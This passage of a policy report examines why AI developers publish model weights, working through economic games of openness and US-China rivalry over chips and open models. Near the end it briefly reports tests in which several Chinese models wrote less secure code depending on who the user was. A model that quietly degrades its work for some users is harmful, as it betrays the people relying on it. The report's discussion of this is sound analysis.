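Any return Nvidia and Amazon get from publishing weights would appear in other parts of their accounts. Diamant says Amazon's chip revenue is growing at a triple-digit percentage rate, but that growth began before Ergo existed. Amazon can afford to wait for a return. It made a profit of $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which ABC Money says gives it more room to give away weights than a smaller laboratory has. Wei Sun, chief analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks open models may bring work to a company's cloud and hardware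 but that lasting revenue from them remains uncertain.

Meta and Alibaba have published weights for years and know better than any outsider what they gained from it. Both still publish some of their models, presumably because they think it worthwhile, but both now charge for their best ones.

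## What do economic models predict about how open a developer will be?

Economists have tried to work out when publishing an AI model is profitable by using games, which are mathematical set-ups where each firm's best choice depends on what the others do. They write down what each firm earns and spends, then calculate what a firm interested only in profit would do. The results show which assumptions lead a firm to publish, and a few are hard to guess beforehand, but they can't show what Meta's managers actually think. Two games deal directly with openness.

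### A developer and the firm that adapts its model

Qiu and colleagues start with two firms, one that develops a general-purpose model and another that adapts it to a particular job, such as reading contracts. The firms first bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses an openness level ω between 0 and 1. At 0 it doesn't release the model, slightly above 0 it offers restricted access, and at 1 it publishes every component with no limits on use. Finally, the adapter decides how much to improve the model.

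The remaining symbols are:

- α0: the performance of the developer's model before adaptation.
- α1: its performance after adaptation. The game assumes that revenue equals α1.
- δ: the share of revenue that the developer collects on a closed model.
- ε: the developer's indirect reward for an open model, mainly reputation, as a fraction of revenue.
- c: the cost of running the model, per unit of performance.
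- θ: the openness that a regulator requires before a model counts as open source.
- p: the penalty or compliance cost that the developer pays if ω is below θ.

The developer's payoff is

U_G = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α1 − α0ω − cα1(1 − ω) − p

where p applies only below the threshold. As the developer opens the model, it gives up its share δ and collects ε instead. The term α0ω is the cost of release, which covers documentation and managing the safety risks of an open model, and it is higher for a stronger model. The developer also pays to run the model, but less so as users take over the hosting.

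The adapter's payoff is

U_D = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α1 − (α1 − α0)²/ω − cα1ω

The adapter keeps the revenue that the developer doesn't take and pays for improvements. Doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. This cost is divided by ω, so a nearly closed model is extremely expensive to improve. The last term is the adapter's share of the running costs.

The adapter will keep improving the model until a little more performance costs as much as it brings in. Setting the derivative of U_D with respect to α1 to zero gives

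1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω − 2(α1 − α0)/ω = 0

and solving for α1 gives the adapter's best response:

α1 = α0 + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

The second derivative, −2/ω, is negative, so this is a maximum. The size of the improvement depends on openness and on how the firms split the money, but not on how good the model was to begin with.

These formulas come from the first version (July 2025) of *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), which contains two errors. The condition for the adapter to take part divides by c − δ as if it were always positive, but when c is smaller than δ, the adapter always takes part. The formula for the developer's best ω also has a sign error, so it is safer to compare payoffs directly. A revised version was later published at the NeurIPS conference. Its abstract describes the same two firms and choices, though the details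 may differ.

### Why developers open weaker models

Suppose δ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and c = 0.1, and there is no penalty. These values are illustrative, not estimates. The table compares a strong model with a weak one.

| Starting performance α0 | Openness ω | Performance after adaptation α1 | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 0 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.175 | 0.029 | 0.761 |
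| 1 | 1 | 1.45 | −0.275 | 1.103 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 0 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.074 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.293 |

If the developer keeps the strong model nearly closed, the adapter can't improve it and revenue stays at 1. The developer takes 0.5, spends 0.1 on running the model and has 0.4 left. If it opens the model fully, the adapter raises performance to 1.45 and the developer's reward is 0.725, but the release costs 1, so the developer loses 0.275. The developer gets only 0.04 from keeping the weak model closed. Opening it brings a reward of 0.275 and costs 0.1, leaving 0.175.

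Full openness adds 0.45 to performance in both cases, which multiplies the performance of a model that started at 0.1 by 5.5 but raises that of a model that started at 1 by only 45%. The revenue the developer gives up and the cost of release are both ten times larger for the stronger model. With these values, the developer switches from fully open to fully closed when α0 passes 0.25, and never prefers partial openness.

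Without the release cost, the developer would open even the strong model, since 0.725 is more than 0.4. But ε = 0.5 is generous, because it makes reputation worth half of all revenue. If release is free and ε is only 0.15, the developer again keeps the strong model closed (0.4 against about 0.22) and opens the weak one. So the prediction holds only if either the release cost rises with the model's strength or the reward for openness is well below what closed sales bring in. The second assumption seems safer for a company such as Anthropic, which has little else to sell.

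The example also holds δ fixed, but Qiu and colleagues let the firms bargain over it. They find that a developer with a weak model and little to gain in reputation often chooses partial openness, because the adapter's improvements are worth more than the revenue the developer gives up. As the model's starting performance rises, the developer again prefers to close it.

A regulator can change these choices, for example by giving open-source models an exemption that closed ones don't get. In one of the paper's cases, with α0 = 0.1, each firm earns about 0.048 without any rule. A required openness of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 raise the developer's payoff to 0.058 and the adapter's to 0.109. The firms can't reach this result by themselves because it requires the adapter to promise the developer 97% of the revenue from closed use. Without the penalty, a developer with that promise would earn more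 by closing the model, which would leave the adapter almost nothing.

Strong models are harder to regulate. In the worked example, a rule requiring full openness would never make the developer open the strong model, because the developer would lose money by complying. A penalty above 0.4 would make it withdraw the model. A rule requiring half openness would work with a penalty of about 0.37, but it would move nearly all of the developer's profit elsewhere.

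### Keeping a customer for a second period

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the concern that a developer selling access may later lose customers to a competitor. In the November 2026 version, an incumbent developer supplies a deployer, a firm that builds an application on the developer's model. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model, and the deployer can switch.

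As the deployer's staff use the incumbent's model, they learn where it fails and which instructions work, so adapting the same family of models again is cheaper. In the basic game, this experience doesn't help them adapt the entrant's model. The incumbent's published tools and technical details do help, because the deployer can reuse them. Openness therefore brings the incumbent more business now but makes it easier for the deployer to switch to the entrant later.

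In the first period the incumbent chooses its openness η (eta), up to a maximum, and charges either a high or a low fee w per unit of use. The deployer earns θ per unit of use, so it keeps θ − w. (The letter θ was a regulatory threshold in the other game, and c now scales the cost of adaptation.) It chooses the quality Q of its application, and people use a better application proportionally more. Its cost is cQ²/(1 + η), so its best choice in the first period is

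Q1 = (1 + η1)(θ − w1)/(2c)

In the second period, experience divides the cost of staying with the incumbent by 1 + kQ1, where k is the strength of learning. The incumbent's earlier openness divides the cost of switching by 1 + η1. Both developers open their models fully in this period, as there is no later customer to lose, and both charge the low fee. The deployer therefore stays if

kQ1 ≥ η1

In other words, it stays when its private experience is worth at least as much as the public material. The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

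- Harvest: charge the high fee, open fully, and accept that the customer will leave.
- Defend: charge the high fee and restrict openness just enough to keep the customer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot. This allows more openness than Defend without losing the customer.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the choice with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas then give these results:

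| Learning k | Incumbent's choice | Fee | Openness | First-period quality | Incumbent's total profit | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 7.81 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.92 | Incumbent |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | 9.00 | Incumbent |

When learning is weak, the incumbent would have to hide so much to keep the customer that present sales would suffer badly. It therefore publishes everything and earns what it can before the customer leaves. At k = 0.20 the customer's experience is more valuable, but full openness would still drive the customer away, because kQ1 would be only about 0.63 while η1 would be 1.5. The incumbent cuts openness to 0.33, where kQ1 equals η1. As learning gets stronger, it can publish slightly more without losing the customer. At k = 0.25 it becomes more profitable to give up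 the high fee as well. Use is then three times as high as under Defend at k = 0.20, and the experience this builds keeps the customer despite much greater openness.

Openness thus falls sharply when k passes about 0.19, rises slowly, and then jumps at about 0.24. This pattern appears only for some parameter values, and with others one or more of the three strategies never appears. It also depends on the assumption that the deployer considers only the current period when deciding how much to invest. A deployer that foresaw its own dependence might invest less or demand better terms.

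If the incumbent bought the deployer and required it to keep using the incumbent's model, the incumbent would choose full openness, because the deployer could no longer leave. This may help explain the early Llama releases. Meta was an important user of its own models and had no paying API customers to lose, although the game wasn't designed with Meta's advertising business in mind.

### The openness trap

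In this game, a law that made every developer open its models fully would usually help the firms that adapt them. An incumbent that chose Harvest is already fully open, so the law changes nothing. One that chose Defend becomes more open at the same fee, which raises total welfare (the profits of all three firms plus the benefit to users).

Under Dominate, the law can reduce welfare, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. With k = 0.26 and the other values as before, the incumbent charges 0.5 without a law and chooses an openness of 1.41, already close to the maximum. The law raises openness to 1.5, which is enough to make the deployer leave next period even at the low fee. The incumbent then has no reason to keep the fee low, so it charges 2.5. First-period quality falls from 5.42 to 3.13 although the model is more open. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by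 8.4 in the second, when the deployer can adapt the entrant's model more cheaply. The net loss is 4.6, or about 3% of total welfare.

In their example, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the values they study. At k = 0.25, the incumbent also raises its fee, but the law increases welfare. Just above the upper limit, the incumbent could open fully at the low fee and still keep its customer, so the law wouldn't give it a reason to raise the fee.

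The trap can disappear under different assumptions. If the deployer can apply some of its experience to the entrant's model, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the deployer and may never choose Dominate. The trap can also disappear if published material is less useful for adapting a rival's model. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25 and k = 0.26, the law reduces welfare if the deployer has no other costs per unit of use, but increases it if computing and data cost 0.25 per unit. If the entrant has to pay to enter the market, a law can let in a rival that the incumbent would have kept out. In that case, welfare rises with the example's values and an intermediate entry cost.

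The trap is therefore possible in theory, but it is a poor argument against openness laws in general. It is more useful as an example of how developers can change their prices in response to a policy. They can do the same when the policy is a subsidy. Suppose the low fee is 0.8, k is 0.183 and the government pays the deployer 0.5 per unit of use. The incumbent switches from Dominate to Defend and raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The deployer then pays 2.0 even after the subsidy, and openness falls from 0.62 to 0.38. Like the trap, this happens only in a narrow range of k, and at some lower values a small subsidy makes the incumbent open fully instead.

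### How the predictions compare with actual releases

The prediction that developers open weaker models fits much of what companies have done. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and published an open version, Muse Spark Open, only after announcing the stronger Wonder models, which it kept closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss but not its flagships, and Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max while promising weights for smaller models. Qiu and colleagues offer evidence from 15 models, none later than 2024. Pythia, a research model with no closed components, scored 893 on a ranking based on users' preferences, while Google's Gemini, with 92% of its components closed, scored 1380. But the relationship was loose, since Meta's Llama 3 scored slightly higher than GPT-4 and much higher than Claude 2, which was more closed than either. Newer models also tend to be stronger and more commercial, so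 the correlation doesn't show that developers close models because they are strong.

In the game, a developer closes its model once performance passes a fixed level. Taken literally, that prediction has failed, because the open-weight models of 2026 are far stronger than the closed ones of 2023. The prediction makes sense only if performance is measured relative to what customers can get elsewhere, and the game includes no other developers.

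Moonshot is harder to explain, because it published a model about as strong as the Qwen4-Max that Alibaba kept closed. The game can produce this difference if the two companies would earn different amounts from a closed model. With α0 = 1 and c = 0.1, a developer that could collect half the revenue from a closed model would open it only if ε were above 0.97, while one that could collect a tenth would open it if ε were above 0.69. Moonshot has more trouble than Alibaba selling access to foreign businesses, so it should be more willing to open its model, as it was. But an ε of 0.69 is still a very large reward for reputation. Moonshot also earns money from hosting K3 and from its licence, whereas a fully open developer in the game has no such income.

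Part of the reward for openness may come later. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate the value of openness to developers from data on Hugging Face and the models' documentation. They find that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. They attribute the rest to future gains, as more firms build on an open model, the developer learns from their work, and its next model improves and attracts more users. However, they infer these gains by assuming that developers chose the level of openness that served them best. If a company published too much by mistake, or did so to sell more chips, the method could count that as an expected benefit from better models. Jamison and Yu call their estimates preliminary.

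Jamison and Yu also cite two related results. Habibi (2025) finds that the incentive to publish may decline as a model approaches the frontier, which supports the link between strength and closure with different evidence. Leisten (2025) shows in theory that a developer can profit from openness when a complement such as hosting earns enough. That explanation fits Amazon and Nvidia better than reputation does.

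The two-period game is harder to compare with real releases, because it assumes that the competing models are about equally capable and nobody has measured k. Prices offer a rough check. Kimi K3 was open-weight and relatively expensive, as in Harvest. Qwen4-Max is closed and cheaper, which doesn't match any of the three strategies. This mismatch doesn't clearly refute the game, since "high" and "low" refer to the fees one company could charge, not to a comparison between two companies. Xu and colleagues warn that differences in capability, complementary products and marketing can produce the same patterns as learning. To measure learning, they suggest giving teams of programmers different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing the cost of new tasks on that model and on a rival.

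A bigger difficulty is that in the game only the developer sells access to its model, whereas seven companies were offering K3 within days. A deployer that runs downloaded weights itself doesn't pay the developer's fee. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main example is Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and sells its own hosting for them. The game probably fits Alibaba better than it fits a small laboratory whose models run mostly on other people's machines.

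### What the games leave out

Neither game includes catastrophic harm. If a published model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims' losses would not count in any player's payoff. The developer in the first game pays α0ω, part of which is for managing safety risks, but this does not include damage to others. Both papers say that a regulator would have to consider safety separately. "Welfare" in both games therefore covers only profits and the usefulness of applications, and a small chance of a very large harm could reverse a result that openness raises it.

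The analysis also leaves out state backing. In the worked example, the developer of the strong model would need an extra 0.675 to make full openness as profitable as a closed release. A government that wanted its country's models to spread abroad could provide that much, for instance through cheap computing power, and the developer would publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. A government could also pay a developer to keep a model secret.

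The first game has a single developer and the second has one incumbent and one entrant, whereas a business in 2026 can choose among many suppliers. Both papers leave competition among several developers to future work. Once one developer publishes a good model, the others can't charge as much for a closed model of similar quality, so each release could make the next one more likely. A release could also lead a top developer to spend more on staying ahead and share less.

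Finally, a developer in these games can keep its model's abilities to itself by restricting access. Distillation makes that assumption less realistic. If copying were easy, closing a model would protect less revenue, and the payoff of 0.4 for the strong closed model would be too high.

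## How does rivalry between states shape which models are released?

A government can change a developer's decision about its weights with a subsidy, a trade blacklist or a shortage of chips, none of which appears in the economists' games. The American and Chinese AI action plans both call for open models, as Daniels and Dohmen (2026) note in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a study for the research institute RAND. Yet the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

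### Why Chinese developers publish

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. A laboratory short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving its current customers. If it publishes its model's weights, other companies will serve many of those customers on their own chips. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives this as one reason Chinese start-ups publish weights, and this explanation is consistent with Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity in July.

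*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, compares the biggest known American and Chinese training runs of 2025. The American run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Chinese laboratories responded to this gap by making their models efficient. Many use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each token. This also makes the models cheaper for outsiders to run, and so more attractive to download.

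Chip controls can't be the whole explanation for open releases, since Meta and Mistral published weights without facing a chip shortage. Chinese laboratories also found ways around the controls, mainly by renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

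In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the rentals by requiring suppliers to get a licence to sell advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Existing data centres have 90 days to get licences, according to Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that those serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

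The rule may give Chinese laboratories another reason to publish their models' weights. It restricts the computing that data centres provide to Chinese companies, so it seems to leave an American company free to download Kimi K3 and sell access to its own customers. But laboratories also need chips to train models worth publishing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers constrained by both the rule and American rivals' measures against distillation. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's chips, with a target of 2027.

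Chinese developers also save money by building on one another's models. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families to imitate R1's reasoning at lower cost. (Luong lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, but Stanford HAI makes clear that only the smaller versions were.) ByteDance, TikTok's owner, adapted another Qwen model to caption videos. Neither company had to pay for the initial training of the Qwen models it used.

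China as a whole gains when Alibaba publishes its model weights, but Alibaba's own gain is less obvious, because it pays for the training and its competitors enjoy the savings. The benefit to others is an externality, so a company that cares only about profit will provide too little of it, unless publishing also brings in customers or official favour. Companies outside China benefit too. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service chatbots.

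Another motive for releasing open models is attention abroad, which helps start-ups find investors, engineers and customers and helps the Chinese government present itself as generous. The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and a further plan of July 2025 promote open-source AI and "equal rights to develop and use AI". Stanford HAI reads this as an implicit contrast with American export controls. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that downloadable models have a practical advantage because they can go abroad without an export licence.

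Luong emphasizes the role of industry. In August 2025 China's State Council set targets for the use of AI in industry, science and public services, and free models make it cheaper for factories to adopt AI. Luong describes a loop in which factories that use the models produce data that isn't on the web, this data is used to build better models, and those models spread to more factories. These models can be small, so limits on advanced chips barely affect them.

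The evidence for this loop is thin. Luong's main example is a Guangdong factory that used AI for quality inspection, cut repair rates by 20% and saved more than $140,000 a year. This doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. A factory that runs downloaded weights on its own machines keeps its data unless it decides to share it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, complained in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered".

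Many of the subsidies Luong lists also help closed models. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and the government helps users pay for API access. These measures better explain why China has so many models than why so many of them are open.

### How much the Chinese government decides

China's shift toward open models looks more like a series of separate decisions by companies than a single decision, although Luong writes that China "has opted to go all in" on openness. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and, according to Stanford HAI, apparently succeeded with little or no direct state support. China's premier invited its founder to a high-level symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Baidu's chief executive was one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published the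 weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, after open competitors had done well.

Alibaba has changed course more than once on whether to release its models' weights. Webster, who also co-wrote the Stanford HAI brief, reports that Alibaba kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed earlier in 2026. It then published weights for its Qwen 3.8 Max models and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. In November it kept Qwen4-Max closed. This sequence seems more likely to come from a cloud company trying different ways to make money than from government orders.

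The Chinese government has helped, but mostly indirectly. It has backed open-source technology since at least its 2017 AI plan, educated many engineers and helped build computing infrastructure. Some companies have had more help than others. Z.ai, for example, has state investors. A growing number of local governments also offer money to organisations that work with open-source communities.

The number of open Chinese models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, by Luong's count from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Luong says the rise corresponds with state funding and policy support. It also corresponds with the release of ChatGPT, which set off a worldwide rush to build models. The American count nearly tripled over the same years, to 622.

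Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so it can't have considered the release of Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Chinese companies therefore seem to decide for their own reasons whether to publish, within limits that the government could tighten at any time.

### Will China keep its models open?

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3. He urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports. Other parts of the speech suggest that this encouragement had conditions, although Homeland Security Newswire describes it as unconditional. Webster points out that Xi's next main point was to "ensure security and controllability", and that he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Xi's phrase about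 "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 plan, so encouraging open source was hardly a new policy for language models.

By 16 July, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. A Homeland Security Newswire article predicts that the organization will spread Chinese AI abroad and warns that it could also ration access. The article also reports that China's planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that its standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them. These rules might only require better documentation, or they might require developers to get a permit before publishing a model.

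Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would persuade Chinese officials to stop a release, because the best models need expensive hardware and anyone trying to reach the Chinese public online has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance. A major cyberattack using a Chinese model is a more plausible trigger, since it could damage Chinese systems and the country's reputation. So is a demonstration that a model can help someone develop a new pathogen. Even then, officials might require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data rather than forbid the release.

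Chinese officials also have some reason to wait before restricting open models. People in Silicon Valley commonly put the best Chinese open models about six months behind the best American ones. If so, an unexpected danger will probably appear in an American model first, and China can still block its own next release. This reasoning would no longer hold if Chinese models took the lead, so their success could make the government more cautious.

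There are some signs of tighter control. Stanford HAI cites reports that some DeepSeek executives were under travel restrictions, and points to the government's crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020. But Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, almost four months after Xi's speech, and Alibaba had good commercial reasons to keep Qwen4-Max closed. A general ban therefore looks unlikely for now. Conditions on releasing the strongest models seem more plausible, especially since standards are already being drafted.

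### What the United States has decided

The US government endorsed open models in July 2025, in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan gives two familiar reasons: independence from a single supplier and control over sensitive data. It adds that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, so the United States needs leading ones "founded on American values". But it lets each developer decide whether to release its models openly.

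By 2026 the most popular open models were largely Chinese, and officials were arguing about whether to restrict them. Much of the argument concerned the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American firms can't supply without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, says the department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025. An interagency panel later approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

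In July, Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models, shortly before the industry letter against restricting open weights. US officials discussed measures short of a ban, such as limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. In China, the state-run Global Times quoted experts who saw the reported plans as a sign of American anxiety (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

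A listing might not have kept the models out anyway, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says it would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, whereas someone who downloads weights is receiving something from it. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, and Z.ai kept publishing. In September 2026 Hedlin named its GLM 5.3 among the most capable open-weight models. A listing doesn't remove weights from the internet, but it can make it harder for a laboratory to buy chips, and it may deter American hosts that would otherwise pay the laboratory for a licence.

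As of mid-October, the US government had not listed any developer of Chinese open-weight models over distillation accusations, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A month later, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers still feared a ban, perhaps a law against downloading and deploying their models. The congressional commission's November proposal on sensitive systems is only a recommendation.

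At the start of December 2026, the United States had tightened its controls on chips but had no general ban on Chinese weights. It had put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, on the Entity List, as Tom's Hardware reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. China's Foreign Ministry complained that the chip rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA.

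Congress may tighten chip controls further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push by members of both parties to put stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. Democrats won both chambers in November and will choose the committee chairs in January.

Congress has also considered a bill to help American models compete, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Representative Gabe Evans introduced in August 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to look for barriers to the adoption of American open models and work with companies to remove them, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries" for security risks, censorship and other faults, and publish comparisons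 of their cost and performance with those of American models. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (Global Times) calls this a double standard, because the bill promotes American models while advertising the risks of foreign ones.

The bill is fairly mild. Evans's office mentions neither a ban on Chinese models nor money for training American ones. Public comparisons would help a hospital choose a model, and they might even favour a Chinese one on price. A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, and PolicySoup's online bill tracker, *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), lists it at the committee stage. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

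Other proposals would give American companies a reason to release open-weight models. The leading laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests granting it if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Daniels and Dohmen recommend incentives for permissive licences, more support for open models and a "recalibration" of export controls. Meta and Amazon published strong models in late 2026 without either scheme, and both presented them as alternatives to Chinese ones. So far, Chinese competition seems to have done more than American policy to encourage American companies to release open models.

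### What third countries gain and risk

Few countries can afford to train a leading model, so most adapt one from elsewhere. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by the government programme Geniac, as Japan's largest model. Homeland Security Newswire reports that people who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, another company with Geniac funding, used Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme also chose Qwen for its flagship model, Sea-Lion.

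Countries that build on an existing open-weight model get a strong model without paying to train it from scratch, so they can spend their money adapting it to local languages and needs. Rakuten's copy of DeepSeek's model would also keep running if DeepSeek closed.

Countries that build on foreign open models also inherit faults they may not know about. Luong warns that Chinese models may censor topics to comply with domestic rules, and cites a US government finding that DeepSeek's open models are more exposed to cyber risks than comparable American ones. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. A country can test for such faults and try to correct them with fine-tuning, but only if it knows which model it has. It is a little worrying that outsiders had to learn the origin of a partly state-funded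 Japanese model from a configuration file.

Singapore relies on China for the model behind Sea-Lion and on the United States for the chips that run it. It could build the next Sea-Lion on weights from Meta or Mistral, although its engineers would have to repeat much of the adaptation. Replacing the American chips would be harder. Since November, companies in Singapore have needed an American licence to import advanced chips, because the Commerce Department thinks the chips are too likely to end up in China.

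Switzerland has tried to do without foreign weights. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training code and documentation of its data. Researchers can therefore check how the Swiss team made the model, which they can't do with DeepSeek V3. Apertus is much smaller than the leading models. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. The Swiss team trained it on Nvidia chips, so it still relied on American hardware.

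Poorer countries often lack the machines to run a large model and have to rent them. Stanford HAI notes that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other parts of sub-Saharan Africa. A government that uses such a service gets little of the independence that an open-weight model usually brings, because Huawei controls the machines. The government could move the same model to another host if it found one it could afford.

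### Does openness strengthen a country or its rivals?

The best argument for openness as a national strategy is that engineers tend to keep using the models they start with. Suppose an engineer in Jakarta picks a Chinese model because it is free. She writes software that works with it, trains her colleagues to use it and publishes improvements that the Chinese developer can adopt. Her next project will probably use the same family of models, and her company may rent Alibaba's cloud to run it. If enough engineers do the same, Chinese technical choices become standard and American companies lose sales. There is some evidence of the effect on technical choices. DeepSeek popularised large mixture-of-experts designs among open models, and Luong reports that they are now standard in leading models.

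The best argument against publishing a model's weights is that a rival can use them too. Meta paid to train Llama, and many Chinese laboratories built their first language models on it. Less than two years after Llama's release, DeepSeek had a model good enough to alarm American investors. A hostile army can also download published weights and use them without being observed.

Llama probably saved Chinese laboratories time when they had little experience, but that doesn't mean they would have failed without it. According to Stanford HAI, AI scientists around the world already knew some of DeepSeek's methods, and China had spent years training the engineers who used them. Keeping Llama's weights private would have slowed some laboratories, but they would still have had the published research.

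How much a release helps a rival depends on who is ahead. If Chinese open models are six months behind the American frontier, K3 gives the US government little it couldn't already get from an American company. China can therefore publish its best models and take customers from American firms while giving its main rival few military advantages. If an American company published its best model, China might gain those six months at once. The United States therefore has more to lose from publishing its best models, and it can get much of the benefit of openness by publishing models that only match China's. Meta and Amazon are doing roughly that, although for their own commercial reasons.

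This comparison covers only the two leading countries. A smaller hostile state or a criminal group can't buy the best closed models as easily as the US government can, so it gains more from any strong open-weight model, whichever country releases it.

A state is also likely to get less influence than the argument from habit implies. When a Japanese bank runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, China receives no payment or data from the bank, and no record of what the bank does. The table compares this with other ways to supply AI, using inferences from how each arrangement works.

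| What the foreign user has | What the supplying country gains | What it can withdraw later |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model through an API | Fees, some information about use | The model itself, immediately |
| An open-weight model on the supplier's cloud | Hosting fees, some information about use | The hosting, though the user can take the model elsewhere |
| An open-weight model on the user's own machines | Reputation, improvements that users publish, sometimes licence fees | Future versions and technical help |
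| Chips | The purchase price | Future deliveries and repairs |

The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how much power the US government has over a hosted model, but it gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. A state that wants many foreign users may therefore have to give up much of its power over them.

A government can still gain some influence abroad from models released with open weights. A model that avoids certain political subjects will keep avoiding them on a foreign server until somebody retrains it, which many users won't do. This benefits a government that cares how people abroad discuss it. But the government can't adjust that influence once the weights are released, and users who notice it can remove it or choose another model.

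The supplier's remaining power is to withhold future versions. Chinese laboratories release new models every few months, so a country that lost access to them would keep its old systems but slowly fall behind. That would hurt most if there were no other supplier, but by December 2026 there were several. China would also find it hard to single out one country, because anyone can download a model that Moonshot publishes openly. To keep a new model from people in Japan, China would have to stop Moonshot from publishing it at all, and would lose new users everywhere else.

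## How far do open models trail closed ones, and who can use them?

Careful estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best closed ones, a range that includes the usual guess of about six months. The estimates differ because researchers use different tests and count the months differently. The strongest open-weight models also need machines that few people own, so a short lag doesn't mean that everyone can use each new ability a few months later.

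### How to measure the lag

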